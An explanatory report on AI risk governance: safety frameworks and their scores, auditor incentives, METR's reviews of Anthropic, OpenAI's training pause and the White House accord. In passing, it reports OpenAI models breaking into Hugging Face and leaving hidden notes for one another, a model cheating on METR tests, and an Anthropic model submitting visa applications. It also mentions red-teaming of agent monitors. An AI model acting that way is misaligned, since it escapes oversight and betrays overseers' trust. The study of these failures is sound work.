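A company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published that December. To qualify, it must adopt an AI policy, assess risks repeatedly and examine how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must compare its safeguards with a reference list and justify any omissions. It must also run internal audits, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures. A certificate covers this management system and doesn't mean that a particular model is safe.

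Neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a maximum level of risk for a product. NIST advises stopping development or deployment when the risk is unacceptable, but states that its framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot. It identifies emotional dependence as a moderate risk, adds a reminder to take breaks and tests that the reminder appears. Senior managers accept the remaining risk, and an auditor confirms that every step was completed. The company could satisfy the standard and still sell a chatbot that sends lonely people messages pleading with them not to log off. Meta's rules on romantic chats with children had likewise gone through legal, policy, engineering and ethics staff.

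Process standards are still useful because they require a company to name who accepted a risk and record why, which a regulator or court can later examine. Even this practice is incomplete at frontier developers, since Bengio and colleagues found that the developers' safety frameworks do not fully align with international risk management standards.

### Twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured how far AI companies' risk management is from that of older high-risk industries. They assessed the twelve companies that had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover the same four parts of risk management that Bengio and colleagues describe. Two researchers scored each company from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others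 checked the results. Vague promises, such as "we may consider", scored lower than firm ones.

The last column below combines the highest score that any company received on each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Highest company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
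| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

A company could score three times the median by adopting what its peers already promise. The possible gain is largest in governance, where AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have long had. Analysis is harder to improve because even the best practices combined score only 39%. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to estimate some of these risks well enough to set good limits.

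The weakest areas include several of the tools described above:

- **Unknown risks:** Nine companies scored zero on processes for finding kinds of risk they hadn't listed, and none scored above 10%.
- **Acceptable risk:** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give the probability it would tolerate.
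- **Limits for safeguards:** No company scored above 10% for setting measurable limits on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attackers.
- **Loss of control:** The median score for measures against models escaping human control was 6%.
- **Independent checks:** Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

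The study scored the promises in one document per company, without checking whether the company kept them or whether the promised measures worked. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore isn't the share of its risks that it controls, and a company with strong private controls but a short framework would score badly. Of the 65 top scores, 16 came from outside the five leading developers, perhaps because a company with weaker models can make ambitious promises that it won't soon have to keep.

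SaferAI also had a stake in the results. It had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%, and three of the study's six authors had worked on the benchmark that supplied its criteria. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so critics can check them. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. They are best read as a measure of how much outsiders can hold a company to, and by that measure even the leading frameworks leave most decisions open.

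### Which risks large companies admit

Most companies that use AI have no frontier safety framework, but they do publish annual reports and policies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind the expert survey on AI risks, examined 539 such documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. An AI model searched them for mentions of 24 risks, and people checked its classifications.

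Of the 100 largest companies, 32 didn't acknowledge any of the risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest didn't either, plus or minus about 8 points. Companies mentioned discrimination more than any other risk. None of the 100 largest mentioned competitive pressure to release unsafe AI, although experts had rated it among the most severe risks. Of 13 developers of general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values.

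A company that doesn't mention a risk in public isn't necessarily ignoring it. It may have recorded the risk in a private register, or its lawyers may have advised against admitting it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks but only 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported a measure without naming any of the 24 risks it might address. The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic, which weren't listed when the researchers drew it.

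Disclosure can affect behaviour when it is compulsory and comparable. Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that British companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to publish them. For AI, they recommend that companies list the risks they face and the measure that addresses each one, so that outsiders can spot serious risks left unaddressed.

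### OpenAI stops a training run

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is a rare publicly known case of a frontier developer's internal controls stopping expensive work. On August 18, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had committed to pause if a model reached the "Critical" level.

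OpenAI attributed the pause to both its models' break-in at Hugging Face and its August 7 finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. A full two-week pause that was over by August 18 would have started by August 4, so the break-in or early test results probably prompted it before OpenAI settled on a rating.

The controls had also failed to prevent the break-in. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and hadn't covered every run in which models could use tools. Staff later disclosed that the models had left one another notes on a hidden message board for months. After OpenAI learned of the attack, it quickly stopped models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

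OpenAI acknowledged that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers. Altman expected later releases to be affected, but not the next ones, according to a Chinese report, Yicai's *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026). Investors were already disappointed that OpenAI's revenue had grown by only 18% in the second quarter, while its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

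A company under that much pressure had good reason to keep training, which makes its safety explanation more believable. But Liu also quotes sceptics who point out that outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly. OpenAI could answer them by letting an independent reviewer see when it made each decision, what evidence it had and which runs it stopped.

The Critical rating did not end work on Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. The control changed the conditions under which OpenAI could continue, as its framework was designed to do. It is unclear from this case whether the company would have given up the model if the safeguards had taken a year.

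### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

About six weeks after announcing the pause, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked on the kinds of tools described here. Wang had helped lead the company's safety-case programme. Korbak and Balesni had worked on ways to monitor models' written reasoning. They had also taken part in the Hugging Face investigation, in which Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator.

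OpenAI says the three researchers broke its rules on confidential information. A spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* said an investigation had confirmed this and found a pattern of misconduct. On October 9, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI didn't publicly specify what each person had shared.

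The researchers say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they also feared the company would retreat from a recent safety commitment, which OpenAI denies.

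Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control details that might help someone attack its systems, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to see the written rule, the material the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated other people who did the same, but OpenAI holds nearly all of that evidence.

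The pause was easier to assess because OpenAI had published a rule in advance for when to stop. It had no comparable public rule for what its safety staff could discuss with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, argues that if conduct considered normal one month can lead to dismissal the next, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Staff who are unsure may stay silent even if OpenAI was right about these three people.

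The researchers sent their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. Stelling and colleagues had given the company 90% for board oversight but only 25% for protecting staff who speak up, because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but includes no commitment against retaliation. The committee could examine the evidence for the dismissals and publish a clear procedure for sharing information with evaluators. It could also require someone outside the management chain to review any future dismissal of a person who recently raised a safety concern.

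## Whether outside audits work when the audited company pays

OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed is hard to judge because the company holds nearly all the evidence. An external audit should help in such cases, but a frontier developer usually chooses its reviewers and decides what they can see, and sometimes pays them. A reviewer who writes a harsh report may lose the next assignment to someone more lenient.

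Suppose a developer pays an audit firm $4 million a year, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%. A harsh report would then cost the firm an expected $1.6 million in next year's fees. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering that a lenient report was false, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $32 million to make honest reporting more profitable. If a second team's checks raised that chance to 20%, a penalty above $8 million would be enough. If someone other than the developer assigned and paid the firm, a harsh report would not put its fees at risk, so even a small penalty would deter a false one.

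To be useful, an audit needs an independent auditor who has access to the evidence that the company's own staff rely on and enough time to test it. The company also has to face some consequence if it fails the audit. Even an independent auditor can add little by reading only published documents, and full access doesn't protect anyone if the company is free to ignore the report.

### An experiment with factory auditors

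The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and a certificate renewed every two years, which they could lose for filing an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

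Prices suggested that many audits were not genuine. Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factory managers said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up at least part of their readings.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

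| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool of money |
| Fee | Whatever the two sides agreed | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced repeat measurements for 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the others |

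Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, they also took readings at a sample of factories audited under the ordinary rules. The auditors there didn't know their work would be checked, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what the factories were emitting.

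Under the ordinary rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they probably attracted less attention than very low readings would have. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Several firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Comparing each firm's work under the two sets of rules gave the same result. Firms behaved differently when someone else chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

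About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other factories, about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator could order a factory to close or cut off its electricity, and it saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so their managers had the most to fear from an accurate report.

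The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced nearly all of it as one package. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could offset an auditor's higher fee with a bribe. With checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seem lenient, because factories would hire them. Even under the full reform, factories knew when auditors were coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. Roughly three in ten factories submitted no audit, with or without the new rules.

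### What would transfer to AI

Much of this reform could apply to AI with little change. Developers could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the first team's tests without warning.

A bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy in AI audits because someone has to know the right answer. Two chemists who sample the same outlet a few days apart should get similar results, but two teams testing the same model may not, even if both are honest. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

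Gujarat's factories had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could shut them down, whereas AI developers mostly set their own limits. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them already know the developers well. METR, for example, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

### Audits of social media platforms

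The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a closer test of audits at companies that profit from engagement. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. They choose the auditor, but the auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, can't have recently sold them other services related to the audit, and can't do the job for more than ten years in a row.

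The Act does better on access, since platforms must let auditors see their data and premises and must answer their questions. Auditors give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month after receiving the recommendations to explain how it will follow them or why it won't.

Auditors have more difficulty checking whether a platform has met the duty that matters most for engagement, to assess and reduce risks such as harm to users' mental health. The law sets no figure for how much compulsive use is too much, so an auditor has to judge whether the platform's assessment was reasonable. In the first reports, published in late 2024, some auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating.

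In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding.

The Commission had opened this investigation in February 2024, nine months before the first audit reports came out, so the audits didn't prompt it. The finding is preliminary, and auditors and regulators may have looked at different periods and evidence. Still, it was the regulator, using its own powers, that challenged the design. A firm that a platform hires for a yearly audit seems better suited to confirming that a complaint form exists than to telling the platform that its most successful features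 are harmful.

### Anthropic's rules for outside review

No comparable law requires Anthropic's reviews, but the company has published detailed rules for them. Its safety framework requires a full external review of a risk report when two conditions hold: the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the second condition applies.

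Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to ask for a review at any time. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used this power for the August risk report.

Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and a reason to be candid. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also can't be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The rules don't forbid Anthropic from paying a reviewer. They warn against teams that depend "entirely" on AI companies, so a firm that gets most of its income from them could still qualify.

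The access rules are generous. Reviewers receive the private version of the report, and Anthropic may remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They publish their own assessment, including whether they agree with the redactions in the public version and whether the redacted material bears on any disagreement, but they can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

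The timing is less favourable, because executives have normally approved a report, along with any release plans that depend on it, by the time it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to complete reviews before the board considers a report, but doesn't promise to. A critical review could therefore arrive after customers have begun using the model, and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to change anything in response.

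### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before its assessment of November 2026, and it became more critical over that time. In its first review in October 2025, METR (2025) considered the redactions justified on balance. The following May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claims about the risk from automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed to reveal much. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

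The company then gave METR much more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29. They held around 15 interviews, studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, and saw forecasts for a future model. They had eleven weeks, far longer than most testers get before a release, and didn't have to finish in time for a launch.

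Anthropic did not pay METR for this work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations. METR does accept free use of companies' models, which is worth money, and in this case it used them mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was based partly on an index that Anthropic adapted from the research group Epoch AI. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'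 models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research explained about 80% of the current acceleration.

The published numbers leave room for doubt, since a figure of 1.1 would mean that little had changed. METR had stronger evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

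Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November question was more commercially sensitive, because rivals would like to know how a company speeds up its research. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere, since helping rivals move faster could make the race more dangerous, but the redactions also protect its lead.

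### A number just below two

The most revealing result concerned Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

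Brinsa reports that, by METR's calculation, one of the main measures in the private report pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the pace of progress, so readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from its threshold than its own figures implied.

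METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, and also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

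Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in its share-sale filing that it had met the threshold. Outside scrutiny may have made the declaration harder to postpone. But Anthropic had the same data as METR and its own legal reasons to be open with investors, so it might have made the declaration anyway.

The declaration should also make outside review compulsory. Anthropic says that once the threshold is met, it will have at least one disinterested outsider do a review, and its next risk report is due by about mid-February 2027. It is unclear whether that report must get a full review, because the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic thought its newest released model probably hadn't done so by itself. The company could settle this now by promising one.

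### Can Anthropic's guest also be its auditor?

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. By October, six METR employees had desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

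In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it were required to be as independent as an accountant doing an audit.

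METR's published record weakens the charge that closeness makes it lenient. It criticised the February report in May, and in November it told the public that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic responded to the first criticism by widening METR's access, the opposite of what an auditor who fears losing a client would expect. METR also doesn't need the fees. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, according to its own updates. But the November findings may also have helped Anthropic, because investors about to buy its shares might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast.

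The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access and decides what METR may publish, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors because the law put them there. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or was providing meaningful oversight. Anthropic could reduce the problem without any new law by signing a contract that guarantees access for several years and lets only the Trust end it early.

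### Proposals for a stronger system

Audits differ so much in depth that "independently audited" means little by itself. In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposed grading audits on four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. After its first review of Anthropic, METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have been reliable if a developer had tried to game them. A published grade would help readers judge how much to trust a clean result.

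An auditor can reach a higher grade by attacking a company's controls instead of reading about them. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reported a similar exercise at OpenAI with a similar result. In these tests, as in the repeat measurements in Gujarat, the auditor produces new evidence that the company didn't select.

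Pooled funding would remove the developer's control over the auditor's income. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year would raise $50 million, and other developers would contribute too. The fund would need trustees whom the developers don't appoint, or it would have the same conflict of interest.

Rules that assign auditors to companies have been harder to pass in other industries. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States set up a body that decides who may audit public companies and can fine auditors for poor work. Duflo and colleagues noted in 2013 that three former heads of the securities regulator also supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. They knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

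There are so few qualified AI evaluators that random assignment would often choose among only three or four. It would still help, mainly because the developer couldn't reject an auditor for being strict. A fixed term of perhaps three years would also protect the auditor from dismissal after a bad report, and changing auditors at the end of the term would give a new team a chance to find what the old one missed.

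### Secrecy, cost and scarce expertise

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private, because details about safeguards can help attackers and details about training can help rivals. Attackers can also steal information from evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Having auditors work on the developer's premises and equipment reduces this risk, since less confidential material leaves the building.

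The developer need not make the final decision on redactions. Under Anthropic's rules, a reviewer may object to a redaction but can't reverse it. A neutral person with access to the full text could settle disputes, and the company could release some material after a year, when it would be much less useful to rivals. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand the complete November report, which would give the evidence to people with the power to act on it.

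Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time. If each of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had six permanent auditors, at $500,000 a year each including computing, the total would be $27 million a year, or about 0.05% of OpenAI's revenue alone. Smaller developers would find a full team expensive, so the depth of the audit should depend on how capable a company's models are.

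Finding those 54 people would be harder than paying them. They need to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, and many people who do have worked at a developer or have friends there, so strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink an already small pool. The shortage also affects the evidence that auditors examine. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5, notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the evaluations, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. An audit adds little to that evidence if the auditor consults the same three people.

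A deeper problem, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make claims precise enough to verify. An audit could then give weak evidence official approval. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can develop better standards.

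Auditors can do useful work before those standards exist if they start by checking facts, such as which version of a model the testers used, how many days they had, whether the monitoring software covered every training run, and whether the public report matches the private one. METR, for example, noticed that Anthropic had told the public "not yet by a factor of 2" while its own figures came to 1.97. It needed only to see both versions of the report and be free to describe the difference.

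## Rules, liability and insurance that apply to every rival

METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic permits it, and a rival that admits no outside examiners avoids both the effort and the risk of a bad report. A law could require every developer to accept the same examination. Careful companies would benefit most, because a company that waits to release a model loses customers only if some rival is free to release sooner.

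In the two-firm example, a rule that made both firms test for three months would leave each with 49.4 instead of 47, so both should welcome it. If the rule bound only one firm and the other rushed, the bound firm would get 19.4. A rule therefore has to cover every company that could take customers from a firm that is still testing.

The fine multiplied by the chance of catching a violation also has to exceed the gain from releasing early, which is 27.6 in the example. If a regulator catches half of all violations, a fine of just over 55 is enough. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 276, which is nearly three times the value of the whole market and more than either firm could pay. Once the fine reaches the most a firm can pay, only better detection helps. A regulator that can block a release, as drug regulators can, depends less on fines.

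### What became of the promises of 2023

Without a law, rivals can try to bind one another by all making the same promise. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing their models with red teams, sharing information about dangers and protecting model weights from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

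In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described.

The companies' average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that had signed early also tended to score higher. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company met every indicator, so most of the commitments were achievable.

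Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and the other five met only about half of the indicators. Competition would be expected to do the most damage here, because strong security is expensive and customers rarely see it. But companies may also have scored low because they kept their security measures secret. They had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and detailed descriptions of security measures can help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also develop few models of their own.

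A high score is also ambiguous, because the company might have done the same things without the commitments. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments, which assigned nobody to monitor them. They suggest that companies should report what they did within, say, six months of making a promise, and whether the promise changed their behaviour.

### Rival chief executives call for a slower pace

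Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Within nine hours on September 12, four industry leaders endorsed a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) records what each said, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) also reports the commitments on outside evaluators.

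| Leader | Position | Specific commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies need to pace the development of frontier models | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed with Amodei | Give the same access, and sell no shares to the public in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Amodei's direction is correct, but the details need work | None |

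None of the four named a speed or a date. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were a bid to have regulation written in their favour. OpenAI later halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, and Anthropic paused general releases on November 30. Each company acted alone and can resume when it likes.

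On September 29, Amodei, Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. The company's own controls monitor a model during training and deployment. An internal team checks that those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

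The companies added dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold the board committee's first meeting, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

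The accord asks companies for a little more than many already do. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that companies already followed several of its practices, and that such controls had not stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. The outside auditor and the board committee could still matter at companies that have neither.

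The accord does poorly on the three needs of a common rule. Microsoft, Amazon and every developer outside the United States have not signed it. Each signatory chooses its own auditor, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells such audits and would gain from stricter standards, but she is right. The experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat showed that written rules do little when the factory hires and pays the auditor.

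The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The federal task force following up on the accord has sounded stricter. In October, after an Anthropic model in testing submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on October 15 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It has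 until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

### Would competition law forbid a joint slowdown?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers then get less and pay more. Courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits. They are more lenient towards joint research and technical standards, and weigh the benefits of these against the harm to competition.

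Antitrust law may permit some forms of cooperation on AI safety and prohibit others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses options that include testing each other's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and pausing development once a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. A joint pause carries more legal risk because it directly limits output, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent one.

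A concern for safety may not be enough to justify an agreement to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead engineers to do shoddy and dangerous work. The court answered that Congress had decided in favour of competition, and that a private group couldn't make an exception because it thought competition unsafe. An AI company that defended a joint pause on the grounds that racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

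Companies can reduce their antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department to review a planned agreement or by registering joint research, for which a 1993 statute softens the penalties. Antitrust rules also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests. Altman has likewise said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to address safety.

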